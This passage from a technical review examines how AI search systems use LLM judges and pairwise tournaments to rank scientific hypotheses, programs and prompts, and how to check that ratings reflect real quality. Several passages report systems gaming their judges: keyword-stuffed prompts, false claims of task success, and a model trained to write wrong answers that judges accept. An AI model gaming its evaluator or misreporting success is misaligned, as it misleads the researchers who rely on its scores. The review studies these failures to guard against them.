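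The drugs without earlier evidence come closer to testing the ranking, because the researchers took the highest-ranked ones that met their condition and did not use DepMap scores. Of the three drugs, only KIRA6 worked. It halved the survival of one type of leukaemia cell at 13 nanomolar, but took 517 and 817 nanomolar to do so in two others. Three drugs are too few to tell whether the ranking helped.

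The antibiotic resistance study involves the ranking directly. The researchers knew why certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, but had not published the answer. They gave Co-Scientist one page of background and two earlier papers. It suggested five research topics and ranked the correct one first, which a random order would do one time in five. This is encouraging, but it is a single case.

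In another evaluation, six cancer specialists gave generally high ratings to 78 drug proposals. Another oncologist had already removed implausible ones, so the ratings apply only to the proposals that remained.

### How Robin ranks its candidates

Robin also uses a judge to compare hypotheses in pairs, but it ranks them to decide what to test next, and the laboratory results inform the following round of ideas. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Their preprint describes a ranking step that differs from Co-Scientist's in several ways:

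| | Co-Scientist | Robin |
|---|---|---|
| Model that writes hypotheses | Gemini 2.0 | OpenAI's o4-mini |
| Judge | Gemini 2.0 | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Schedule | Favours similar ideas, newcomers and leaders | Every pair for up to 25 candidates, 300 random pairs for larger pools |
| Rating | Elo | Bradley-Terry |
| Main use of the ranking | Choosing hypotheses to develop repeatedly | Choosing an experiment and drugs to test |

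Robin first ranked ten proposals for laboratory experiments, each based on a different possible cause of the disease. It chose one that measures how well retinal cells clear away debris. This choice mattered because all the drugs Robin proposed afterwards were meant to improve that process. But in a round robin of ten, the winner plays only nine matches, so its rating has a standard error of about 116 Elo points.

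Robin then proposed 30 drugs, which form 435 pairs. The judge compared 300 of them, so each drug played 20 matches on average. That gives a standard error of about 78 points per drug, enough to separate strong candidates from weak ones but not the fifth from the sixth. With 100 candidates and the same limit of 300 comparisons, each would play only six matches on average.

Ghareeb and colleagues also adapted the judge to human preferences. Experts compared pairs of Robin's drug hypotheses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used their decisions to write the judge's prompt. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten, whereas two random selections of ten from 30 would share about 3.3. Some of this agreement may arise because the prompt was based on the experts' decisions. A test on a new disease, with experts whose decisions weren't used to write the prompt, would be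 more convincing.

When a comparison was repeated, the judge chose the same hypothesis 88 percent of the time and the experts did so 61 percent of the time, though greater consistency does not make the judge more accurate. If every expert had the same chance of picking their preferred hypothesis in each comparison, a 61 percent repeat rate would put that chance at about 73 percent. The experts' inconsistency limits how closely any judge can match them, so 7.25 out of ten may be closer to the best possible result than it looks.

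The researchers first tested the top five candidates in Robin's ranking. These included Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK and which earlier studies had linked to better clearance of debris. Robin used the results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of those. The most effective was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which Japan has approved for glaucoma. Robin's analysis found a 7.5-fold increase in debris clearance, while a human analysis of the same data found a 1.75-fold one.

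Taking the top five drugs directly from the list tests the ranking more cleanly than letting experts choose, but Robin's researchers also tested no low-ranked drugs for comparison. If Robin's judge overrates a drug and the researchers test it, the result can correct the mistake before Robin proposes its next candidates, whereas Co-Scientist may build several new hypotheses on an overrated one before anyone runs an experiment. Robin's experiments can't correct the opposite mistake, because the researchers never test a good drug that the judge ranks too low.

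## How to pick parents and survivors from the ratings

A search uses ratings to choose which candidates become parents, which survive to the next generation, and which one to return at the end. The selection rule determines how quickly the search narrows to the top-rated candidates, and so how much harm a wrong rating does.

### From a rating to a choice

The simplest rule keeps the top few candidates and drops the rest. If old and new candidates compete for the same places, a strong old one stays until enough better ones arrive. Another rule keeps the top few unchanged as elites, discards the weakest and rewrites the rest.

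Random draws apply weaker selection pressure. When tournament selection draws two of six candidates at a time, the top-ranked candidate wins a third of the draws, because it appears in five of the 15 possible pairs and wins all five. The fifth-ranked candidate beats only the sixth, so it wins one draw in 15.

A small ranking error does little harm here. If the judge swaps the two best candidates, the better one's chance of being drawn falls from 5 in 15 to 4 in 15. A small error can do more harm with a strict cut-off. If a search keeps six of twelve candidates and the judge swaps the sixth and seventh, the search permanently discards the better of the two.

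Both rules use only the order of the ratings. Choosing parents in proportion to their ratings works badly with Elo, because the starting value is arbitrary. If ratings start at 1200, a candidate at 1400 is only 17 percent more likely to become a parent than one at 1200. If they start at 200, the same 200-point lead makes it twice as likely. If larger gaps should count for more, the ratings can be converted to odds first. A 200-point lead then makes a candidate 3.2 times as likely to become a parent, whatever the starting value.

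### How selection amplifies the judge's errors

Noisy ratings are a reason to discard few candidates at a time. Suppose the true strengths in a large pool have a standard deviation of 174 Elo points, and one good candidate is exactly that far above the average. With the standard errors for four and ten even matches, the search would wrongly discard it this often:

| Share of the pool kept | Four matches each | Ten matches each |
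|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 48% | 37% |
| Top half | 16% | 6% |
| Top three-quarters | 2.5% | 0.2% |

Strong selection also reduces variety. Suppose a tenth of a large pool shares some trait, the judge always rates candidates with that trait higher, and offspring copy their parents. After three generations, the trait's share rises to 57 percent with two-way draws and 94 percent with three-way draws. Three-way draws therefore nearly eliminate the alternatives, whether the trait is a better explanation or just a confident tone.

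A weaker bias takes longer but has the same effect. If a confident tone wins 60 percent of matches between otherwise equal candidates, and a single match decides each draw, confident candidates grow from 10 to 43 percent of the pool in ten generations. If each candidate's rating instead comes from eleven matches, the confident candidate in a draw has the higher rating about 68 percent of the time, and confident candidates reach nearly 80 percent of the pool in the same ten generations. More matches reduce random error, so selection follows the judge's preferences more closely, including the mistaken ones.

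A search can slow this down by drawing parents at random, discarding fewer candidates, or limiting how many survivors may share a parent or propose the same drug. Such a limit needs no extra judge calls. All three measures also slow the spread of real improvements, so they make the most sense when the researcher has little reason to trust the judge.

### How HypoEvolve breeds hypotheses

HypoEvolve, the drug-repurposing search by Liu and colleagues, chooses parents by two-way draws and survivors by a strict cut-off. About 60 percent of the time, the model writes an offspring from two parents, either by merging their compatible mechanisms (combination) or by looking for a different explanation (inspiration). Otherwise it changes a single parent, either by replacing the drug and keeping the argument or by questioning the assumptions and looking for another explanation. It also applies one of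 these changes to 15 percent of the offspring with two parents.

The Bradley-Terry ranking covers the six parents and six offspring together, so an offspring has to beat existing hypotheses to survive. The program adjusts each new set of fitness values to line up with the survivors' previous ones. This puts all the fitness values in a run on a common scale but doesn't affect which hypotheses survive.

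The top-rated hypothesis gets one-third of the draws, but because most offspring have two parents, it is a parent of half of them on average. If parents were chosen at random, it would be a parent of 27 percent. If the judge has overrated it, half of the next generation may inherit its weak claims. Liu and colleagues warn that selection can spread unsupported assumptions across generations in this way.

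The judge favored hypotheses produced by inspiration and drug replacement. Over 94 runs, inspiration produced 28 percent of offspring but 53 of the 94 final hypotheses. Drug replacement produced 17 percent of offspring and 23 of the winners. Combination and questioning assumptions each produced about a quarter of the offspring, but only seven and four of the winners, respectively. Another 7.5 percent of offspring were unchanged copies of a parent, which the program made when the model returned nothing. A strong hypothesis and its copy can take two of the six places, leaving less room for other ideas.

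A run takes 206 model calls, of which 167 are comparisons. That is close to the 168 comparisons the program would need if it reused old verdicts. The six survivors have already been compared with one another, so each new generation adds only 51 new pairs, for a total of 15 + 3 × 51 = 168. Judging every pair afresh in each generation would take 213. Reuse saves about a fifth of the comparisons, but a wrong verdict between two hypotheses counts again in every generation that both survive.

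### How HypoEvolve compared with six baselines

Liu and colleagues tested HypoEvolve on 34 types of cancer against six other methods. All the methods used the model gpt-5.4-mini, the same literature search and the same list of 61 drugs, and each had to commit to one hypothesis before the researchers looked at any outside data. The DepMap score measures how much more the cancer depends on the drug's target than cancers usually do. The Open Targets score comes from a database of evidence linking genes to diseases. The averages cover the cancers for which every method gave an answer, 26 for DepMap and 29 for Open Targets:

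| Method | Model calls | Cost per run | DepMap | Open Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypoEvolve | 206 | $0.56 | 0.171 | 0.426 |
| Tree of Thoughts: develops several lines of reasoning and keeps the best | 31 | $0.09 | 0.115 | 0.329 |
| Debate: revises hypotheses after criticism | 17 | $0.08 | 0.070 | 0.192 |
| Single pass: writes one hypothesis | 1 | $0.004 | 0.039 | 0.163 |
| Static reranking: compares 15 fixed hypotheses | 227 | $0.55 | 0.035 | 0.175 |
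| Self-consistency: looks for agreement among 40 samples | 42 | $0.21 | 0.029 | 0.133 |
| Co-scientist scaffold: writes, ranks and gives feedback | 288 | $0.71 | within 0.007 of single pass | within 0.013 of single pass |

HypoEvolve came first on both measures, and its lead over a single pass held on 27 cancer types not used to develop the method. Its lead over Tree of Thoughts is less certain. The DepMap difference is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.011), but the Open Targets difference could be (*p* = 0.13). Tree of Thoughts also cost about a sixth as much, and the researchers didn't test it with a larger budget.

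The Open Targets scores are also hard to interpret because giving the same drug as the answer for every cancer type beat HypoEvolve. The researchers picked that drug using seven cancer types, and on the other 27 it scored 0.483, compared with 0.429 for HypoEvolve. On DepMap, HypoEvolve beat this constant answer by 0.092, so DepMap is better evidence that the search matches drugs to particular cancers. But the judge's instructions, to prefer drugs that act on something specific to the cancer and not to reward general toxicity, closely resemble the DepMap score. The gain may depend on having such a clear description of what the outside measure rewards.

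The static reranking result is the most worrying one for anyone who relies on ratings. Static reranking compares every pair among 15 hypotheses and returns the top one, which scored no better on DepMap than a single draft. Another test makes it less likely that the drafts were too alike for ranking to matter. When the outside data was used to pick the best of six single drafts, that draft's DepMap score was within 0.032 of HypoEvolve's. Even a handful of drafts therefore usually contained a much better drug than the average one, but ranking 15 hypotheses through pairwise matches did not identify it.

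The co-scientist scaffold did equally poorly, but it is a small imitation of Google's system. It writes five hypotheses in each of three rounds, ranks them in a growing pool and gives the model feedback for the next round. Unlike Google's Co-Scientist, it doesn't rewrite or combine its leading hypotheses. It also runs on a small model from another company and stops at 15 hypotheses, so its result is weak evidence of how well Google's system works.

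The scaffold's tournament appears to have had little influence on later candidates. Feedback was the only way its ranking could affect new hypotheses, and turning feedback on changed the scores by −0.017 on DepMap and −0.010 on Open Targets. Repeating the run without feedback changed them by similar amounts, +0.012 and +0.028. For about 60 percent of cancers, the scaffold chose the same drug with and without feedback. If feedback does almost nothing, the scaffold is effectively ranking 15 independent drafts, which would explain why it scored about the same as static reranking.

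### Fitness-guided and random parents

To find out whether choosing parents by fitness helps, Liu and colleagues replaced the two-way draws with a uniformly random choice and left everything else unchanged. The table shows how much higher the outside scores were with fitness-guided parents:

| Hypothesis | DepMap | Open Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest in the population | +0.088 | +0.218 |
| Population average | +0.075 | +0.128 |
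| Best in the population | +0.015 (*p* = 0.99) | +0.002 (*p* = 0.93) |
| The one the search returned | +0.090 (*p* = 0.064) | +0.156 (*p* = 0.002) |

This is good evidence that the ratings carry some information about the outside scores, since breeding from higher-rated hypotheses would not otherwise raise the population average. But choosing parents by fitness did not produce a better top hypothesis. The average rose because the weaker hypotheses caught up with the best.

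Loss of variety could produce the same pattern. The outside scores depend only on the drug and the cancer, so if all six hypotheses propose the same drug, the weakest, average and best scores are identical. Breeding mainly from a good leader spreads its drug through the population, which raises the weakest and average scores without finding a better drug. The search's final hypothesis improved about as much as the population average, as one would expect if it was close to a typical survivor.

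The experiment covers only the choice of parents. In both versions, the ratings still determined which six hypotheses survived and which one the search returned, so the total effect of the ratings could be larger.

Other changes to the search made no reliable difference to the results. On eight cancer types, with one run per setting, the researchers tried ten hypotheses instead of six, five generations instead of three, and different rates of crossover and mutation. They also removed crossover and mutation, so that the search could only copy and rerank its first six hypotheses. This raised the DepMap score by 0.034 and lowered the Open Targets score by 0.121, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With so few cancer types, the study could easily have missed real effects.

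### How OpenDeepThink improves programs

*OpenDeepThink* selects more gently. After comparing each of its 20 programs with four random opponents, it drops the bottom five. The next pool of 20 contains the top five unchanged, plus the model's rewrite of each of the top fifteen. Because a top-five program gets two places in the new pool, one program and its descendants can fill at most eight of the 20 places after three generations.

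After three generations, the search runs a denser final round of ten matches per program and returns the top-rated program. This takes 285 calls in total: 20 to write the first programs, 55 per generation for 40 matches and 15 rewrites, and 100 for the final matches. Calls within a step can run in parallel, so eight steps of about 200 seconds each take roughly 27 minutes.

The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro on 192 programming problems with hidden tests. They called a problem hard if at most 35 percent of the first 20 programs passed and medium if between 35 and 95 percent did. These are the shares of problems solved:

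| Program submitted | Medium (75 problems) | Hard (64 problems) | All 192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial program | 76% | 11% | 61% |
| Top-rated initial program | 95% | 23% | 72% |
| Top-rated after one generation | 97% | 42% | 80% |
| Top-rated after two generations | 96% | 42% | 79% |
| Top-rated after three generations, with ten matches each | 99% | 50% | 83% |
| Perfect choice from the initial 20 | 100% | 50% | 83% |

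The first two rows use the same programs and differ only in how the answer is chosen, so the gap between them is the effect of choosing by rating. Ratings added 19 points on medium problems and 12 on hard ones. On medium problems, the three generations of rewriting added only four more points.

On hard problems, the final choice was 39 points better than a random initial program. The paper attributes 25 of those points to better programs, because the average pass rate rose from 11 to 36 percent, and 14 to choosing well among them. The 25 points reflect both rewriting and the ratings, since the ratings decided which programs to rewrite and discard. Separating the two effects would require a run with random survivors. The closest available comparison is the baseline in which the model revised each program on its own. Its average pass rate of 33 percent suggests that the ratings may have done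 little for the average program, although it had six rounds of revision and the full search had three.

Using a perfect test to pick from the first 20 programs would have solved as many hard problems as the whole search did, though not necessarily the same ones (last row of the table). The search seems to be good at finding and spreading solutions that the model can already write occasionally. It helped much less with problems the model couldn't solve on its own. In runs with two other models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17 problems had no correct program at the start, and the pass rate on them never exceeded 5 percent.

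Those runs also show that ratings can matter less as a search goes on. With Gemini 3 Flash on the medium problems, the top-rated program initially did 25 points better than the average one (64 versus 39 percent). After the search, the lead was only 7 points (76 versus 69 percent), although the final ratings came from more matches. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the easy problems, the lead fell from 14 to 10 points. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the hard problems, it stayed about the same. When most programs in a pool are correct, a random choice is already likely to be good, so choosing by rating can add less.

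The researchers chose the share of elites by informal tuning, so the results don't show that keeping a quarter is best. Accuracy fell on some subjects outside programming, and they suggest this happened because repeated selection amplifies noise when the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Match critiques as feedback

The reasons for the verdicts can also help the search. Before a rewrite, *OpenDeepThink* gives the model all the judge's one-sentence comments on that program, sorted into wins, ties and losses. The model may fix the program or start again with another approach.

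The researchers tested the comments on 500 programs, of which 306 were wrong and 194 correct. The model rewrote each program once:

| Feedback | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 4 | 44 |
| Praise only | 52 | 7 | 45 |
| Criticism only | 68 | 15 | 53 |
| Comments from four matches | 74 | 6 | 68 |

Comments from four matches raised the net gain from 44 to 68, an increase of about half, though the paper describes it as nearly doubling. The net gain was 64 with two matches, 62 with three and 60 with five. The paper attributes the drop at five to the model having too much to take in, but these small differences look more like chance than an optimum at four. Comments increased the share of wrong programs fixed by about 26 points on medium problems but only 4 on hard ones.

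This experiment isolates the effect of the feedback from that of the rating. A search could use the comments and still choose its survivors at random, so matches can be worthwhile even when the ratings are too noisy to select well, provided the judge's criticism is sound. The comments also help explain why *OpenDeepThink* can replace middling programs without checking that the new versions are better. In the test, the rewrite broke only 3 percent of the correct programs.

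### How DEEVO selects prompts

DEEVO, the system in *Tournament of Prompts*, evolves prompts for a language model, starting with ten and running for five generations. In each generation, it pairs the prompts at random, and the model answers the same task with each prompt in a pair. Two copies of the model debate for three rounds over which answer is better, and a judge names the winner. The model then uses the debate to write a new prompt from the pair. DEEVO fills some places in the next generation with new prompts and the rest with the prompts that have the highest Elo ratings.

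Each prompt plays one match per generation, so after the first generation five winners have ratings above 1000, five untested newcomers have exactly 1000, and five losers are below 1000. If this rule gives the ten places to the highest-rated prompts, it removes all five losers after one match on one task. Even a prompt with a 70 percent chance of winning each match would be removed at this point 30 percent of the time. The paper's pseudocode differs from its text. It sets a quota for newcomers and reserves the other places for older prompts, so some losers survive if the quota is below five. Under either version, the newcomers all have the same rating, so the ratings can't rank them.

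DEEVO's prompt still reached 83.7 percent accuracy on a set of customer-service conversations, compared with 77.3 percent for the next-best method and 68.5 percent with no optimisation. Accuracy fell to 74.1 percent when a single judge replaced the debate. On writing, role-play and humanities tasks, the version with debate won 82 to 95 percent of comparisons against the version without it, but a language model decided those comparisons too.

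The ablation shows that debates helped but not how, because removing them changes the verdicts, takes away the transcript the model uses to write new prompts, and greatly reduces the number of calls. *Tournament of Prompts* includes no run with randomly chosen survivors, so the contribution of the Elo ratings is unknown. The paper reports weak correlations (0.137 and 0.156) between the ratings and the accuracy of the final prompts' predictions, so the ratings account for only about 2 percent of the variation in accuracy.

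### How WATERFALL uses its elites

WATERFALL, the search for reward programs by Triantafyllidis and colleagues, picks its elites from its Swiss tournament results. Up to three candidates within one point of the leader qualify, so a near-tie doesn't exclude a good candidate.

Candidates outside this group aren't automatically dropped. In a separate step, the model reads each candidate's code, history and tournament results, then decides whether to continue training, revise the program, abandon it or declare the task solved. A low-ranked candidate that is still improving can therefore stay. When the model revises a program, it can borrow from the elites' code.

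Triantafyllidis and colleagues compared several versions of their search on one task, in which an agent has to find a key and an artefact to get past a guardian. With Swiss tournaments, the search solved the task after 10 million training steps. A version in which the current winner meets one challenger after another took 50 million steps and produced weaker agents. Two versions had no tournament. In one, the model revised each candidate independently, and in the other, it judged all the candidates together. Both reported success without having solved the task, the first after 1 million steps and the second after 20 million.

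These controls suggest that pairwise matches help prevent false claims of success. They are weaker evidence that the ranking selects better candidates, because both failures came from the decision to stop. A version that judged candidates one at a time but stopped at the same time as the Swiss version would be a fairer test of selection.

The comparison between schedules has a similar problem. On the same saved agents, Swiss and round-robin tournaments produced the same top three at 10 million steps, though the Swiss tournament cost $8.48 and the round-robin cost $15.40. But the full search did better with the Swiss schedule. The researchers point out that this doesn't show Swiss rankings are more accurate, because the searches also differed in how they revised, dropped and trained their candidates.

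### How to isolate the rating's contribution

Only two of these experiments test one use of the rating in isolation. HypoEvolve's comparison with random parents tests how well the rating chooses parents, and *OpenDeepThink*'s comparison between top-rated and random initial programs tests how well it chooses an answer. No experiment on the four systems compares survivors chosen by rating with survivors chosen at random, although mistakes in choosing survivors are the hardest to undo. Comparisons with other complete systems can't isolate the effect of choosing survivors by rating, because those systems also differ in how they write and revise candidates.

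Researchers can test the effect of choosing survivors by rating if they run the matches as usual, then shuffle the ratings among the candidates just before choosing survivors. The number of calls, the critiques and the pool size stay the same, so any consistent difference from the unshuffled search on an external check comes from selection. Shuffling only before choosing parents, or only before the final choice, tests those uses separately.

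Such a test needs many tasks. On the 64 hard problems, the 95 percent confidence interval for *OpenDeepThink*'s 27-point gain ran from 16 to 39 points. Narrowing a similar interval to about five points on either side would take roughly 340 problems, and detecting an effect smaller than five points would take more.

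## How to check that a higher rating means a better candidate

Ratings can rise during a search while the candidates stay the same or get worse. This can happen because of how ratings are calculated, which a few extra matches can reveal, or because the judge is wrong, which only evidence from outside the search can show.

### Why ratings can rise on their own

Elo ratings measure a candidate against the rest of its pool. When *K* is the same for both sides, the winner of a match gains exactly as many points as the loser loses. If every candidate enters at 1200, the mean rating of a fixed pool therefore stays at 1200 however good the candidates become. A Bradley-Terry fit has the same limitation, because adding a constant to every strength leaves all the win probabilities unchanged.

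The top rating can still rise as the search adds candidates, even if the later ones are no better than the early ones. If ratings are normally distributed around 1200 with a standard deviation of 100 points, the best of ten candidates will be rated about 1354 on average, and the best of 100 about 1451.

The leader's rating also rises when the search starts to write worse candidates. A leader rated 1400 should beat a newcomer rated 1200 in 76 percent of matches. If the newcomers should really be rated 1000, the leader wins 91 percent and, with *K* = 32, gains about 5 points per match on average.

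Discarding candidates also changes the mean rating. If a pool of twelve averages 1200 and the search drops six candidates that average 1150, the remaining six average 1250, although none of them has changed.

### Why the leader is usually lucky

The candidate with the highest rating is often good, but it has usually been lucky too. If 20 equally good candidates each play 20 matches, each rating has a standard error of about 78 Elo points. The highest of 20 normally distributed errors is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero, so the leader's rating will be about 145 points too high on average. The ratings alone can't distinguish this leader from a candidate that is actually better.

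Real differences between candidates reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the candidates' true strengths have a standard deviation of 100 points, the leader's rating will be about 237 points above average, but only about 147 of those points will be real. The leader is still the best choice on the evidence, so the search should keep it, but reporting all 237 points as an improvement would be a mistake. A suitable penalty in the Bradley-Terry fit helps because it pulls extreme ratings toward the middle.

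### Checks that use the same judge

The first check is to give the leader new matches and calculate its win rate from those alone. A lead of 145 points predicts that it will win 70 percent of matches against average opponents, while an average candidate that reached the top by luck should win about half. Over 50 matches, that is 35 expected wins rather than 25, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the two cases are fairly easy to tell apart, though 20 matches would be too few. The opponents should be ones the leader hasn't met, because a judge that gives the same verdict whenever a pair meets again would also repeat the verdicts the leader won by luck.

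The second check uses anchors, which are candidates kept unchanged so that ratings from different times can be compared. A search might keep five candidates of different strengths from its first generation and have some members of every later generation play them. In an Elo system, the program doesn't update an anchor's rating after a match. The total number of points can then change, so the pool's mean rating can rise when candidates beat the anchors more often. In a Bradley-Terry fit, the program holds the anchors' strengths fixed.

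Anchors need accurate ratings. If the search picks them because they ranked first, their ratings are probably too high, and so will be the ratings of everything measured against them. Anchors also become too weak over time. An anchor 400 points below the leader wins only one match in eleven, so matches between them give little information. The search can add a stronger anchor every few generations and link it to the old ones through direct matches, but errors accumulate along the chain. Four links with a standard error of 50 points each give a total standard error of 100 points.

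The judge has to stay the same too. Ji and Ding note that some of the model names in their work on Rehearse were aliases, which don't identify a fixed version of a model. A provider can change the model behind an alias, so it is worth replaying some old matches between anchors now and then.

For the third check, the program draws candidates at random from the first and last generations and has them play each other, without telling the judge which is which. It doesn't compare the two generations' leaders because they may have reached the top partly by luck. With 100 matches, a 60 percent win rate for the late candidates has a margin of error of about 10 points. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) compared successive revisions of an answer in this way. When a model kept revising without a judge to stop it, some later answers did worse than earlier ones, such as the fifth version against the second.

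A search that passes all three checks has improved by its judge's standards. These checks can't show whether the standards are any good.

### How a search learns to please its judge

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) reports an ordinary search on four small Python tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round, and the best two were the starting point for the next round. Half of a program's fitness came from tests and half from a pointwise score by Claude Opus 4.8. A separate set of tests, which did not influence the search, measured whether the programs were correct.

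One task was to merge overlapping intervals. In one run, 90 of the 96 programs had a fitness of at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the separate tests, and in another run 93 of 96 did. They merged intervals that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge described what the faulty line did and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. By the last round, average fitness was about 0.97, but the programs passed only two-thirds of the separate tests.

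The gap was there from the first round, so the writing model and the judge may simply have misinterpreted the task in the same way. Selection would then have preserved that error, rather than gradually discovering a weakness in the judge. When Gozel asked the judge to solve the same task, it succeeded once in three attempts. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved it all three times. In a run with that model as the judge, only 4 of the 96 programs had high fitness but failed the separate tests. On two other tasks, the writing model was correct from the start and no gap appeared. Four tasks are too few to say how common the problem is.

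One defence makes the judge write its own answer before seeing the candidate, and accepts only candidates that match that answer. On the interval task, this reduced the number of faulty programs with high fitness to zero. On a task about reading durations, it raised the number from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's own answer was wrong. The defence has no obvious use for open-ended work, which has no single answer to match.

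Asking the judge to solve the task first is still a useful test of the judge, and it cost Gozel 3 to 15 pence per model. The nearest equivalent for research hypotheses is to show the judge pairs of older ideas whose results came out after its training ended and count how often it picks the one that worked.

A search can also exploit a judge's preferences. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system for improving prompts whose judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The optimiser detected this and rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of those words, which raised the scores even though the boilerplate was meaningless.

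Quality can fall even when the search isn't exploiting its judge. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had a model convert pictures of tables into code and revise each result seven times using a judge's comments. An exact measure of similarity to the correct table fell from 0.792 to 0.772 on financial tables and barely changed on a second, more varied set. In a control on 99 of the financial tables, the model got only a general instruction to improve instead of specific comments, and quality fell just as much, so repeated rewriting seems to have caused the drop.

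Kim also tested whether the judge could pick the best of the eight versions. Single scores and matches both did poorly. Only one combination of judge, method and tie-breaking rule beat a random pick on both sets of tables, and it broke ties by taking the earliest version, which helps by itself when later versions tend to be worse. On the financial tables, keeping the first version beat every selection method that Kim tried, so a search should always compare its final answer with one from its first generation.

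### A second judge and an external check

The fourth check is to repeat the matches between early and late candidates with a judge that played no part in the search, preferably one from another model family with a differently worded prompt. If the original judge picks the late candidates 80 percent of the time and the new judge picks them only 55 percent of the time, much of the apparent gain is probably specific to the original judge.

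Agreement between the two judges is weaker evidence. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model was trained on the approval of judges that had no reference answers. When three judges all had to approve, the share of its wrong answers that they accepted rose from 41.2 to 73.3 percent, while its true accuracy didn't change. The share accepted by a fourth judge, not used in training, rose from 56 to 85 percent. The model had learned to write wrong answers that judges in general accept, so the fourth judge clearly wasn't an independent check. A search may do less harm, because a few generations of selection change a model far less than training does.

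The remaining check is external. It compares ratings with a measure of quality that neither the judge nor the search uses, such as an experiment, a hidden test or a known answer. Gottweis and colleagues used known answers when they compared Co-Scientist's ratings with accuracy on GPQA questions. The sample of candidates should include some from the first generation and some with low ratings. The laboratory tests of Co-Scientist and Robin left out low-rated candidates.

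The test should include enough candidates to distinguish a real difference from chance. If seven of ten high-rated candidates and three of ten low-rated ones succeed, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 18 percent of the time. With 30 candidates in each group and the same success rates, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

Comparisons should stay within one task. In Landesberg's data on chatbot answers, 74 percent of the variation in the judge's scores and 81 percent in the reference scores came from differences between prompts.

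Researchers must also avoid tuning the search or its judge on the external measure. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the developers adjusted a judge's prompt on 15 code directories until the judge agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time. With the same prompt, the judge agreed with human labels 51.9 percent of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

### HypoEvolve's fitness and its outside scores

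Liu and colleagues report both kinds of evidence for HypoEvolve. Over three generations, the mean fitness of the six surviving hypotheses rose from 50.0 to 112.2, and the fitness of the best one rose from 81.2 to 125.7. Both increased in all 94 runs.

The method nearly guarantees this result, so it is weak evidence of progress. If the program shifts each new fit so that the survivors' average fitness matches their previous average, mean fitness can't fall. The six parents keep their old average, and the top six of the twelve hypotheses can't average less than the six parents do.

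Ratings would rise even if the judge picked winners at random. By a rough calculation, luck would then add about 10 points per generation, or about half of the 62-point rise. The real judge doesn't pick at random, so luck may have contributed less. The paper also gives the rise as 124 percent, but that figure depends on the arbitrary starting value of 50. With a starting value of 1,000, the same gain would be 6 percent.

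The outside scores are better evidence. To measure how well a drug suits a particular cancer, Liu and colleagues took its score for that cancer and subtracted its average score for other cancers:

| Generation | DepMap | Open Targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.003 | +0.013 |
| 1 | +0.041 | +0.054 |
| 2 | +0.050 | +0.072 |
| 3 | +0.061 | +0.066 |

So the search found drugs that suit their cancers better. The match improved for 21 of 31 cancer types on DepMap (*p* = 0.007) and 25 of 34 on Open Targets (*p* = 0.002). But mean fitness rose for every cancer type, including those where the match did not improve. Most of the gain on DepMap and Open Targets came in the first generation, and the Open Targets figure slipped in the third.

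The gains are also modest. Imatinib, an established treatment for chronic myelogenous leukaemia, has a DepMap score of 0.97 for that cancer, before subtracting the drug's average score for other cancers. A more direct test of fitness would be to check whether the runs whose fitness rose most also had the largest rises in the outside scores.

### OpenDeepThink on Humanity's Last Exam

The programming results for *OpenDeepThink* came with hidden tests that confirmed the gains. The researchers ran a smaller version of the same search on 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with 12 answers per question and two generations. The accuracy of the top-rated answer fell from 58.5 to 54.3 percent:

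| Subject | Questions | Before the search | After two generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 34 | 56% | 61% |
| Computer science and AI | 15 | 67% | 64% |
| Other | 10 | 70% | 40% |
| Humanities and social sciences | 8 | 75% | 50% |
| Biology and medicine | 7 | 43% | 57% |
| Physics | 6 | 33% | 50% |
| All, including two single questions | 82 | 58.5% | 54.3% |

The differences are too small to support the paper's suggestion that the search helps where answers are objectively verifiable and does harm where they aren't. The gains in biology and physics are one question each, the loss in the "other" group is three, and the overall fall is three or four. Computer science, where many answers are verifiable, didn't improve.

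Majority voting is a more informative comparison. Choosing the most common answer in the pool became 3.1 points more accurate over the same two generations, and the average accuracy of the answers didn't fall, so the rewriting doesn't seem to have damaged the pool. The ratings became a worse way to choose from it, although this difference also depends on a few questions.

The ratings could not have shown this, because each generation's fit starts again with an average of zero. When answers are short enough to tally, the researcher can easily compare the top-rated answer with the most common one, without using a judge. If the two often differ, the researcher has a reason to check some of those cases by hand.

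### Predictions compared with training runs

Ji and Ding checked judges' verdicts against public records of automated attempts to improve machine-learning code, which included a measured result for each proposed change. From 39 projects, they formed 296 pairs. Each pair contained two changes to the same version of the code, one that had improved it and one that hadn't. Three language models judged the pairs without seeing the results. When a model gave the same verdict regardless of which change came first, it was right 79.5 percent of the time.

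This is good evidence that matches can predict real outcomes before anyone runs a test, but the predictions got worse as the projects went on. Across all 366 pairs, including 70 in which both changes had worked, accuracy was 82.8 percent early on and 56.9 percent once a project had three or more successful changes. The share of pairs with a consistent verdict rose from 76 to 85 percent over the same period. If every inconsistent pair counts as a coin toss, accuracy fell from about 75 to 56 percent.

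The judges became more consistent as they became less accurate, so agreement between the two orders doesn't show that a search's late ratings are sound. Accuracy may have fallen just because later pairs were harder to judge, since the average gain from a successful change in the same records shrank from 3.6 to 0.3 percent over time. Open-ended searches probably have a similar problem, because their later candidates also tend to be closer together.

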